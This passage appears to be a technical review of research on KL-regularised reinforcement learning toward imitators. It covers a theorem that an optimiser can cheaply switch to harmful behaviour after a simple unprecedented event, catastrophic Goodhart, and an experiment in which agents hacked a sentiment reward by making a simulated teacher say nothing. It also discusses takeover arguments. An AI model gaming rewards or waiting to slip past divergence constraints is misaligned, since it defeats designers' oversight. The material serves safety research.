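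Many targets will do, and some have short descriptions. One choice is the largest power of one half, $2^{-n}$, that lies below the highest achievable product. This target is at least half the maximum, and a program can compute it from $n$ alone. If the highest value is not tiny, $n$ is roughly the number of bits of surprise in the history, meaning $\log_2(1/\xi(h))$. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a standard code that describes a whole number $n$ in about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2(n+1)$ bits, plus a constant that depends on the programming language. Leaving out that constant, the code gives these sizes:

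| Surprise in the history | Length of the target | The same in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 17 bits | 12 |
| 1 million bits | 29 bits | 20 |
| 1 billion bits | 40 bits | 28 |
| 1 trillion bits | 51 bits | 35 |

These figures guarantee only half of the maximum value. Each extra binary digit in the target adds about one bit and halves the remaining shortfall, so ten more digits would bring the policy within about 0.1% of the maximum. For a history with a billion bits of surprise, the whole term would then be about 50 bits, or 35 nats.

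Cohen and colleagues describe their result as independent of the amount of training data, except that new events become more complex. Strictly, this term can grow too, because a longer history usually contains more surprise, but it grows slowly, by 11 or 12 bits for each thousandfold increase. They point out that any simple pattern in how well the mixture predicted the history would shorten the description, and that a designer of such a policy could trade some value for a simpler target.

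### Simple events never run out

As the imitator's data grow, more kinds of event have already happened, so events of a new kind tend to be more complex. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a person's life. Almost everything is new to a baby in its second month, but an adult may need a longer description to name something that happened to them for the first time last month. If this complexity, $K(E)$, rose quickly with experience, a developer could make a given KL budget safe by collecting more data.

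The theorem concerns the simplest event that has not happened by time $t$ but will happen later. As $t$ increases, the complexity of that event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses dates. The arrival of night 16,384 is an unprecedented event, even if nothing else about the night is unusual. It also has a short description, because 16,384 is $2^{14}$. That is the next power of two after 10,000 nights, and $2^{20}$ is the next after a million. Under the code above, the exponent 20 takes less than one bit more to describe than 14, so making the log a hundred times as long adds less than one bit (0.7 nats) of protection.

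Other sequences of dates grow much faster, while their descriptions hardly lengthen. If $f$ is a computable function that keeps rising towards infinity, however slowly, a program can compute the first night on which $f$ reaches a given number $k$. The program needs only the code for $f$, which has a fixed length, and the number $k$, which takes about 17 bits when $k$ is 1,000 and 29 when $k$ is a million. Because there is always another such date ahead, the complexity of the simplest future event stays below roughly the logarithm of $f$ plus a constant, so $f$ eventually exceeds it and stays above it.

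The proposition doesn't limit how long the agent has to wait. In the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, each number after the first is two to the power of the one before. Night 65,536 comes after about 179 years, and the next number has 19,729 digits. An agent with an ordinary lifetime needs a simple event that will happen within it. The next power of two always comes by the time the agent's current age has doubled, but the proposition's full strength relies on dates that no real agent will reach.

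Real environments probably produce simple new events much sooner than the calendar does. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite very large datasets. Power cuts also remain useful to an optimiser after the first one. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a program can count occurrences of an event, which adds only the bits needed to describe the number. "The tenth power cut" is a new event that takes about 7 bits more to describe than "a power cut". If the caretaker behaved well during the first nine power cuts, that doesn't rule out the hypothesis that she will change at the tenth.

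Simple new moments do become rarer, however. Ebtekar and Cohen define a moment's stopping complexity as the length of the shortest program that reads through the history and halts exactly there, and its stopping probability as the chance that a program generated by coin flips halts there. The stopping probabilities of all the moments in a history add up to less than 1, so fewer than 1,024 moments can have a stopping probability of 1/1,024 or more. No program can compute these probabilities exactly, so a developer trying to supervise those moments closely may miss one, and one is enough for an agent that is waiting to switch.

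### Imitators with limited computing time

No computer can run Solomonoff's mixture, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge as the main limitation of their negative results. Programs can approximate the mixture's predictions, and their answers approach the true ones as they run longer. As the approximations improve, the constraint on the imitator therefore approaches the weak one in the theorem. But there is no general way to tell how close an approximation is, so this limit doesn't show how an imitator with a realistic amount of computing time would behave.

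Their defence is that the mixture represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If a method fails when the reasoning is that good, developers should be wary of relying on it as real systems improve. This is a reasonable argument against expecting better prediction to solve the problem. It is weaker as a guide to today's systems, because the proof assumes unlimited time to run hypotheses, which no real imitator has.

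The switching programs all contain a search over possible futures. With two possible acts and two possible observations a night, a hundred nights have $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, possible histories. A program's weight in Solomonoff's prior depends only on its length, not on how long it takes to examine these histories. An imitator that has to predict within a second can't run this search, so it can't give a high probability to whatever the search would choose.

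Suppose the prior also halved a program's weight each time its running time doubled. An exhaustive search through $4^{100}$ histories would then add 200 bits, or about 139 nats, to the program's effective length, and this amount would grow with the agent's lifetime. The imitator could do better by assuming that the caretaker flips a coin to decide every night after the power cut, which gives every sequence of a hundred acts a probability of $2^{-100}$, or 69 nats. The exhaustive search would therefore add nothing to what blind chance already allows, and there would no longer be a ceiling that stays fixed as the agent's lifetime grows.

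Real planning methods are much faster than exhaustive search, and many high-reward policies need no planning once an optimiser has found them. For example, "Leave the heater on every night after the power cut" is a short program that runs instantly. The optimiser can do the searching during training, and the imitator only has to contain a hypothesis that predicts the resulting behaviour. The argument about switching programs therefore also works for a fast imitator, using the length of the simple rule instead of the length of the search program.

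The argument is therefore strongest when the high-reward behaviour is itself simple. A policy that had to outmanoeuvre people trying to switch the agent off would depend on their reactions, so a short, fast rule might not describe it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple *because* they are near-optimal. Their agents' learned behaviour was probably optimal, but it was simple for other reasons.

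Some planning might still be easy to describe using a good imitator of people. To predict what someone will do next, the imitator may have to represent how people pursue goals, and a short instruction could apply that same representation to pursuing the agent's reward. This would give the optimiser roughly human planning ability with little divergence from the imitator. Whether such a policy would come close to the highest possible reward depends on the task.

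The theorem also measures value by the mixture's own predictions. Just after an unprecedented event, those predictions are uncertain about the world as well as about the caretaker, so a policy with high predicted value could fail in reality. That might make the agent less effective, but it does not protect against harm.

### Why a pure imitator can still be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), two of the theorem's four authors, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. This may seem surprising if an ideal imitator always gives some probability to a program that turns into a relentless optimiser.

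Their basic argument is that an advanced imitator, which is assumed to imitate people well, would be unlikely to take control of humanity and let it die out. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did, so such behaviour would be a very poor imitation of any person.

They then reply to six arguments for the opposite view. One of these, which they call the simplicity of optimality argument and attribute to a 2019 post by David Krueger, resembles the reasoning behind the theorem. According to this argument, doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would, so an imitator will at some point find that "acts that achieve this goal" is the simplest description of some of the human behaviour in its data. When asked to act in a similar situation, it will pursue the goal optimally instead of in a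 human way, and the optimal way usually involves taking control of everything that could interfere.

Cohen and Hutter object that an imitator has to explain all of its data, including the cases where people did not act optimally. The hypothesis that people act like ordinary humans in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few special ones is more complicated than the hypothesis that they always act like ordinary humans. They add that human behaviour is never optimal in the sense that the argument needs. For example, someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper is good. No one could accidentally train an imitator on purely optimal behaviour either, since people generally can't tell which acts are optimal.

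The cumbersome hypothesis they reject has the same form as the program $s'$ in the theorem, which copies a person until $E$ and optimises afterwards. The two papers are still consistent. With $\Delta$ at 100 bits, the theorem guarantees these programs a combined weight of only about $8\times10^{-31}$. If the imitator gives optimising behaviour no more probability than that, and developers simply sample its actions, it would almost certainly never start to optimise, even if it met a new event every second for the age of the universe.

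An optimiser changes this because it selects behaviour that earns reward. The probability of $8\times10^{-31}$ then becomes a divergence of 69 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, a total reward gain of about 6.9, or less than 0.001 per night over 10,000 nights, offsets that divergence. The extra bits in the cumbersome hypothesis nearly rule it out for an imitator acting alone, but they give only logarithmic protection against an optimiser.

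The case for pure imitation also depends on $\Delta$ being large. If a harmful behaviour took only 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator would give it a probability of about one in a million after each suitable event, and a widely used system might occasionally show it. Cohen and Hutter argue that a takeover by the imitator is unlikely because it would take a complicated and competent plan, but their argument applies less to simple kinds of bad behaviour.

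Another objection is that there are no data on what a person would do with the power to dominate everyone else, because nobody has had it. As in the power cut example, but on a larger scale, a calibrated imitator should be uncertain about what a person would do. Some of the people it imitates might well abuse such power. But the imitator would first have to acquire that power through actions it predicts a person would take. Cohen and Hutter discuss an imitator that believes it is writing a story about a superintelligent AI. They point out that a human author can describe a takeover in the story but can't write a plan that would work in reality. Reinforcement learning can remove this limit on competence because it rewards whatever works.

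Cohen and Hutter also answer a 2016 argument by Paul Christiano about mixtures like Solomonoff's. He suggested that some of the programs that predict the data well might simulate intelligent beings who deliberately reproduce human behaviour and then insert a well-timed mistake to gain influence over the world using the prediction. If such programs were among the simplest explanations of the data, an imitator would be dangerous even without an optimiser. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to choose which world to reproduce from some distribution over possible worlds. A program that draws directly from the same distribution would explain the data equally well without simulating the beings, so it should be shorter and have more weight. Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems that people will build.

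Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can treat imitators more leniently than agents that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible. A language model trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from an imitator has features of both. The theorem gives a reason not to treat such a model leniently because of the penalty alone. After a simple new event, the model can diverge only slightly from the imitator and still behave in ways that none of the people imitated would choose.

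## How exploiting uncertainty differs from exploiting error

Suppose two agents control the heater. One follows a schedule that a faulty world model predicted would give 15 comfortable hours a day, but it gets 10. The other waits for the first power cut and then leaves the heater on every night, which the caretaker would never do, and it receives all the reward it planned for. The first agent's designers can tell from the reward alone that something is wrong. The second agent's designers see a high reward and a total divergence of 6.9 nats from the base policy, neither of which looks alarming.

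### Disappointed agents and successful ones

The table compares the two failures in their pure forms.

| Question | Exploited world model | Exploited imitator |
|---|---|---|
| What did the program learn? | What happens after an action | What trusted people would do next |
| Is the predictor wrong? | Yes, about the chosen plan | Not necessarily: it can be calibrated but ignorant |
| Does the agent get the reward it planned for? | No | Yes |
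| Does trying the plan expose the fault? | Usually, because the reward falls short | No, and the imitator may come to expect the behaviour |
| What does a longer horizon do? | Errors compound, so the shortfall can grow | A nearly fixed penalty buys more reward |

The most important difference for safety is whether the agent gets the reward. An agent that exploits errors in its world model fails at its own task. This can be dangerous, for example if a car's model wrongly predicts that the car can stop in time, but it also lowers the agent's reward. An agent that exploits an imitator succeeds at the task as the reward defines it, and the designers added the penalty because they did not want that reward maximised.

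Error and uncertainty also need different fixes. The agent can correct a faulty world model through its own experience, but only the caretaker can show the imitator what she does after a power cut.

Planning within the safe horizon limits the harm from a world model's errors. Shorter runs also help against an exploited imitator if the developer uses a penalty. They don't help if the developer instead allows a fixed budget of 7 nats per run, because that is enough for the switch in a run of any length.

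### A planner that allows for its own ignorance

A world model can also be calibrated but uncertain. A planner could keep a mixture of hypotheses about the room's physics and choose the plan with the highest average value across them. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) calls this greedy exploitation and counts PILCO among the methods that approximate it.

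*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed the statistical effect that determines whether such a planner should expect disappointment. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54. The earlier example of a hundred unfamiliar heating schedules is an example of this effect.

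Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_b\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b.$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages to zero, so the average disappointment can't be negative.

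The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. In their *Correction to* that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the figure to 0.54 after finding an error in their simulation. Errors that all the estimates share don't add to the curse. If a world model mispredicts the weather in a way that affects every schedule equally, the ranking stays the same.

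Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by posterior mean, the average true value given the data and a prior. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, whereas a posterior mean is right on average for given data. If $V_i=\mathbb{E}[\mu_i\mid D]$, where $D$ is the data, then whichever option the planner picks after seeing $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}\mid D]=V_{i^*}.$$

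The planner bases its choice only on $D$, which the estimates already take into account, so choosing the highest one creates no bias.

The posterior mean pulls extreme estimates back towards the prior. Suppose the true values of a hundred unfamiliar schedules are normally distributed around 10 hours with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest raw estimate will average about 15.6 hours. The true values account for only a fifth of the variance in the estimates, so the posterior mean keeps only a fifth of each estimate's distance from 10. For the schedule with the highest estimate, that gives about 11.1 hours, so the planner keeps the caretaker's schedule, which gives 14.

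Ben-Haim asks where the planner is supposed to get the prior. If the planner wrongly assumes that the true values have a standard deviation of 4 hours, it keeps four fifths of the distance and rates the same schedule at 14.5 hours. It then abandons the caretaker's schedule and averages 11.1 hours.

### Plans that depend on an unlikely hypothesis

A planner with the right prior is correct on average, but most of its plans may still fail. Suppose the reward is money, and the caretaker's schedule saves \$50 a month. The planner assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that a strange switching pattern would make the electricity company credit the building with \$100,000, and otherwise the pattern saves nothing. The pattern's expected value is \$100, so the planner chooses it over the schedule, and 999 times out of 1,000 it gets nothing. This is not the optimiser's curse, because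 the rare success brings the average saving up to the \$100 the planner estimated.

A Bayesian planner will bet on an unlikely hypothesis about the world only if the possible reward is very large, so a bounded reward limits how much it will risk on one. For example, if the reward is hours of comfort per day, which cannot exceed 24, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 can add at most 0.024 hours to a plan's expected value.

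Other planners look for favourable hypotheses on purpose. Optimistic exploration assumes that the world is as favourable as the data plausibly allow, so that the agent tries things that might turn out well. With $J_f(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $f$, $w(f)$ for the posterior weight and $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of plausible hypotheses, the greedy and optimistic planners choose

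$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}=\arg\max_\pi\sum_f w(f)\,J_f(\pi), \qquad \pi_{\text{optimistic}}=\arg\max_\pi\,\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}}J_f(\pi).$$

Curi and colleagues developed a practical version called H-UCRL. Their model predicts each next state with a margin of error, and a hypothesis counts as plausible if it stays within that margin everywhere. The planner gets an extra set of imaginary controls that can move each predicted state to any point within the margin. It optimises these together with the real controls, using an ordinary planning method.

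The test task was a pendulum that an agent has to swing upright, with a penalty for each action. Averaged over the hypotheses, the expected reward for swinging it up was too low to outweigh the penalties, so the greedy planner left it hanging. H-UCRL solved the task reliably.

An optimistic agent is often wrong about a plan, but it corrects such mistakes by trying the plan on the real system and adding the results to its data. Hypotheses that overestimated the plan's reward then drop out of the plausible set. H-UCRL assumes that the designers know the reward function. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) drops this assumption. Its agent learns the reward and the dynamics together and is optimistic about both, but it still observes the true reward in every real episode. An agent trained on a proxy observes only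 the proxy, so the same process would not correct a proxy that misrepresents what the designers want.

An optimiser held near an imitator behaves much like an optimist about the caretaker. From the dominance bound, for a mixture $\xi$ over hypotheses $\nu$ about her,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\min_\nu\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu)+\ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}\right].$$

The optimiser can choose the hypothesis that best fits its plan, even an unlikely one, because a hypothesis with weight $w$ adds only $\ln(1/w)$ to the divergence. H-UCRL would probably have excluded such an unlikely hypothesis from its plausible set. Acting on an optimistic hypothesis about the room also tests it, whereas acting on one about the caretaker can make the imitator more confident in it.

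### Why averaging corrects values but weakens a constraint

The greedy planner and the imitator both average over hypotheses, but this has opposite effects on safety. Cohen and colleagues do not state the inequality behind this difference in their main text, but it follows from the definition of KL divergence and Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages.

A plan's value under a mixture of world models is the weighted average of its values under each hypothesis, so a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 has 0.1% of the influence. This assumes that the planner keeps the same hypothesis throughout each simulated run. Curi and colleagues note that PILCO and some other methods save computation by drawing a new hypothesis at every step, which treats uncertainty about the model as if it were randomness in the environment.

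KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the averaged probability. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For any run of acts $\tau$,

$$\ln\xi(\tau)=\ln\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(\tau)\;\ge\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\ln\nu(\tau).$$

Subtracting both sides from $\ln\pi(\tau)$ reverses the inequality. Averaging over the runs that $\pi$ produces then gives

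$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu).$$

A policy's divergence from the averaged imitator never exceeds its weighted average divergence from the hypotheses, and can be far smaller. In the two-hypothesis example, the policy of leaving the heater on for a hundred nights diverges from "careful" by 2,072 nats and from "careful until a power cut" by 0 nats. The weighted average is $0.999\times 2072$, or about 2,070 nats, but the divergence from the averaged imitator is only 6.9 nats, so a hypothesis with a weight of 0.1% removes more than 99% of the penalty.

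A policy that copied the caretaker exactly would have zero divergence from her but about 0.001 nats from the imitator, so averaging slightly tightens the constraint on the behaviour the designers want. It makes the constraint far looser on the behaviour they fear. Using the average divergence as the penalty would avoid this, but if "careful" allowed no accidents, that average would be infinite however little weight it had.

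### When the reward itself is wrong

An agent with a perfect world model and a perfect base policy can still do badly if its reward is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a one-way connection between this failure and model exploitation. Whenever a faulty world model reverses the order of two policies, some faulty reward reverses the same pair in the true environment. One such reward scores each action in each state by how many more times the wrongly favoured policy takes it there than the other policy does, with later visits discounted.

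Some errors in a proxy reward cannot come from a faulty world model. For example, if the true reward counts presses of the left button and the proxy counts presses of the right one, a faulty world model could not have produced the difference, because neither reward depends on what happens after a press.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. They write the proxy score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true usefulness and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

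For example, suppose a response from the base policy scores above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1, so the average score is 2. The first policy below copies the base policy, except that it produces scores above 1,000 far more often. The second does the same for scores above a million.

| Scores made more common | Base probability | New probability | Average score | Divergence in nats |
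|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | about 22 | 0.08 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 22 | 0.00015 |

This doesn't work with a light tail. If the probability of exceeding $x$ were $e^{-x}$, raising the average score by 10 in the same way would take nearly 10 nats, however high the threshold.

The high scores need not reflect usefulness. If usefulness is light-tailed and only the errors are heavy-tailed, the score can grow without limit while average usefulness approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. By "catastrophic" they mean that optimisation achieves nothing. The first policy in the table still behaves like the base policy about 99% of the time, whereas an agent that exploits an imitator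 can behave badly every night.

The theorem does not depend on how good the base policy is, so replacing the imitator with the caretaker herself would not help. Exploiting an imitator doesn't require heavy tails, since Cohen and colleagues' theorem limits utility to between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails.

Light tails do not guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues show that relaxing the penalty increases average usefulness without limit if error and usefulness are light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit. But they doubt that independence holds in practice. In one of their examples, only responses of middling usefulness have errors, and those errors are normally distributed. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly finds middling responses with large errors, so usefulness levels off. They suggest that some dependence between error and usefulness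 explains why Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that too much optimisation against a reward model made the results worse.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

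They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. Selecting the chat model's best responses would raise the reward far more at the same divergence. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail. Both models are also small and old by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about current reward models.

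*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) later refined the theory by replacing KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare events more heavily. At any fixed budget, the score then cannot grow without limit for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones, though not power laws such as $1/x^2$. Even so, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 nats for both policies in the table above, while their KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

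*Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the tail as varying from prompt to prompt. But it scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. A heavy tail in this sense would not produce the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe.

### One model as both environment and base policy

Exploiting uncertainty is harder to distinguish from exploiting error when one network predicts both the people and their surroundings. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's side and was also the base policy for the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive.

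The simulated student was the teacher agent's actual environment, so the rewards the agent earned from its replies were real, and by that test the agent did not exploit a model. But if a developer then gave the teacher real students, the simulated student would have served as a world model, and the teacher might earn less reward than it did in simulation. The teacher could also behave as no human teacher would, whether or not the simulated student was realistic.

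A developer could check each role separately. Testing the agent with real students would show whether the reward holds up. Comparing what it says with records of real teachers would give some indication of whether it had exploited the base policy, but those records have the same gaps that made the imitator uncertain.

The two roles can also interact, because the model may treat the agent's actions as evidence about the surroundings. Suppose one building in a thousand has free electricity, and caretakers there always leave the heater on. Caretakers elsewhere leave it on one night in a billion. One model learns to predict both the caretakers' behaviour and the electricity charges, and an agent uses it to plan for a building where it doesn't know the price. If the agent leaves the heater on, the model puts the odds that electricity is free at about a million to one. But the agent's choice is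 unrelated to the price, so the true probability of a charge is still 99.9%.

Whether the agent gets the reward it planned for is a clearer test of which failure this is than whether the predictor is wrong, because this model is perfectly calibrated for buildings run by caretakers and badly wrong about one run by the agent. The agent planned for free heating and will almost certainly have to pay for it, so it misses the reward it expected, as it would if it had exploited a world model.

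In this example, the disappointing bill also corrects the base policy. A charge is impossible under the free-electricity hypothesis, so the first charge reduces that hypothesis's weight to zero. The model again assigns a high probability to the heater being off, and leaving it on for a second night would add 20.7 nats to the divergence instead of almost none. This correction is possible only because the mistaken belief about the caretaker included a prediction about the bill. "Careful until a power cut" includes no such prediction, so no bill could be evidence against it.

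## The experiment with a silent teacher

The imitators in the heater examples were ideal mixtures with invented weights. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested whether a trained language model gives an optimiser the same opportunity. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was then close to the state of the art. The base version had learned only to predict text.

### Rewarding a teacher for cheerful students

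The experiment uses the conversation from the previous section. The agent writes the teacher's lines, and Mixtral writes the student's and also serves as the base policy. Each time the student finishes a reply, a small classifier called DistilBERT rates how positive it sounds on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. The conversation ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with early and late rewards weighted equally.

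Cohen and colleagues wanted a reward that plausibly goes with good outcomes in ordinary conversation but that nobody would want maximised. They chose the student's cheerfulness, which is some sign of a good teacher as long as the teacher behaves roughly as Mixtral predicts.

The agent's own network is a single layer. Its inputs are 12,288 numbers from Mixtral's last three hidden layers and the fraction of the episode remaining, and its output adjusts the scores Mixtral gives to its 32,000 possible next tokens. The layer has about 393 million weights, but it can do little more than recombine what Mixtral has already computed.

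### A budget instead of a penalty

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty on each token's divergence but couldn't find a setting that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything.

Such a setting is hard to find because the penalty for a lasting change of behaviour applies only once. Suppose the change has a base probability of $e^{-10}$ and earns 12 more reward over the conversation. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, the agent makes the change with probability 12% when the coefficient is $\beta=1.5$ and 88% when $\beta=1$. If the conversation is twice as long and the extra reward doubles, the probability exceeds 99% even at $\beta=1.5$.

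Others have had trouble with the coefficient too. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training a model to write code for graphics processors, reports that the reward levelled off with a coefficient of only 0.001. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), training with a coefficient high enough to keep response quality at the base model's level raised the instruction-following score only from 22.22 to 23.00. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that several recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty, so the 2024 claim that all leading models use one is out of date.

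Cohen and colleagues instead built a limit into the agent. It starts each conversation with a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats, and one extra output of its network chooses what fraction of the remaining budget to use on the next token. The program then mixes Mixtral's predictions with the agent's preferred ones in the proportion that gives that divergence. After each token, it subtracts the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that token from the budget. An untrained agent uses a sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token, but it can learn to use nearly all of it on one.

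*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a stricter way to enforce a total budget, intended to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted text. The method releases the budget in equal steps and carries forward whatever is unused. With 10 nats over 256 tokens, an agent would have only 0.039 nats for its first token. But if it imitated the base policy perfectly for the first 128 tokens, it would have about 5 nats saved, so this schedule delays a switch that uses several nats without ruling it out.

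### What the agents learned

The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. They used a large share of it in the first few replies to establish a pattern of blank lines from both teacher and student. After that, Mixtral gave more blank lines a high probability, so continuing the pattern used very little of the budget.

An empty reply scores only 0.5, because the classifier rates it as neutral, but it takes up very little of the transcript. For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 64 tokens and earns 0.9, four fit into 256 tokens and earn 3.6 in total. If a blank exchange takes 8 tokens, 32 fit and earn 16. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for still more replies. As before, nearly all of the KL divergence from this change came when the agents first made it.

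A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the agents with that budget could not guarantee silence. They still used almost all of it to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Despite this tighter limit, empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

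To compare the quality of the conversations, they showed pairs of transcripts to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old in 2024. The table gives the preferred writer of the teacher's lines and the share of pairs it won, with 95% margins of error:

| Pair | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% ± 3.6 | Base model, 96.0% ± 2.2 |
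| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% ± 4.1 | Base model, 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% ± 4.3 | 10-nat agent, 85.7% ± 4.0 |

All six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 300, so each comparison probably used 300 pairs. The age of GPT-3.5 probably matters less for the 20-nat agents than for the 10-nat agents, whose teachers still spoke some of the time, because a judge needs little skill to prefer a conversation to a page of blank lines. Cohen and colleagues report no human ratings. The margins of error don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

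There were only seven runs, three with 20 nats and four with 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. Excluding it is reasonable for studying what a well-optimised agent does, but it leaves only three 10-nat agents and hides that training sometimes fails to find the strategy. The two transcripts they print were the first they looked at, though they say they might have chosen others if those had been especially unusual.

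The experiment addresses only part of the theory. It leaves open whether near-optimal policies tend to be simple, and its runs included no unprecedented event for the agent to wait for. The abstract of the version published in 2025 says that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

### One conversation in 22,026

The 10-nat agents stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral, but Cohen and colleagues guess that they did not stay within 10 nats of the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict. They base this guess on the fact that $e^{10}$ is about 22,026.

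Suppose that the agent shows some behaviour in a fraction $q$ of its conversations and the base model does so in a fraction $p$. Sorting conversations into those that show the behaviour and those that don't can only reduce the divergence, so

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{base})\;\le\;10.$$

*From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), a paper on medical reasoning, uses the same inequality to analyse models that keep repeating themselves. If the agent always shows the behaviour, then $q=1$ and the inequality reduces to $\ln(1/p)\le 10$, so the base model must show it in at least one conversation in 22,026.

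Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that the teacher would repeatedly say nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. If they are right, the agent stays within 10 nats of the trained model but diverges by more than 10 nats from the source of the model's training data. They present this estimate of how rare such conversations are as a guess, and they did not count them in any collection of text.

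The argument also depends on how consistently the agent shows the behaviour. If the agent shows it in 90% of conversations, the base model must show it in at least one in 96,000. At 50%, that minimum falls to about one in 1.9 billion, and silence would have to be rarer than that in real conversations for the argument to hold. Since the 10-nat agents achieved silence with only moderate success, the behaviour has to be defined loosely enough to cover nearly all their conversations, for example as "at least three blank replies", but a looser definition also covers more real conversations.

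It is also unclear which real texts should count. For example, some web pages contain language worksheets with speakers' names followed by blanks for pupils to fill in. These might look very much like transcripts of a silent teacher.

The simulated student may also have made silence easier. Mixtral generated the student's lines at a temperature of 0.05, so it nearly always chose the most likely token. Once blank replies were the most likely continuation, the student would almost never have broken the silence. The budget covers only the teacher's tokens, so the student's blank replies used none of it.

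### Ignorance, misfit or habit

Cohen and colleagues say silence is penalised so little because an imitator readily produces behaviour unlike the demonstrators' if that behaviour is simple. This fits their theory, in which the imitator's probability for silence reflects genuine uncertainty. A few lines of dialogue aren't enough to determine whether the text is a lesson or a worksheet, so Mixtral should assign some probability to both.

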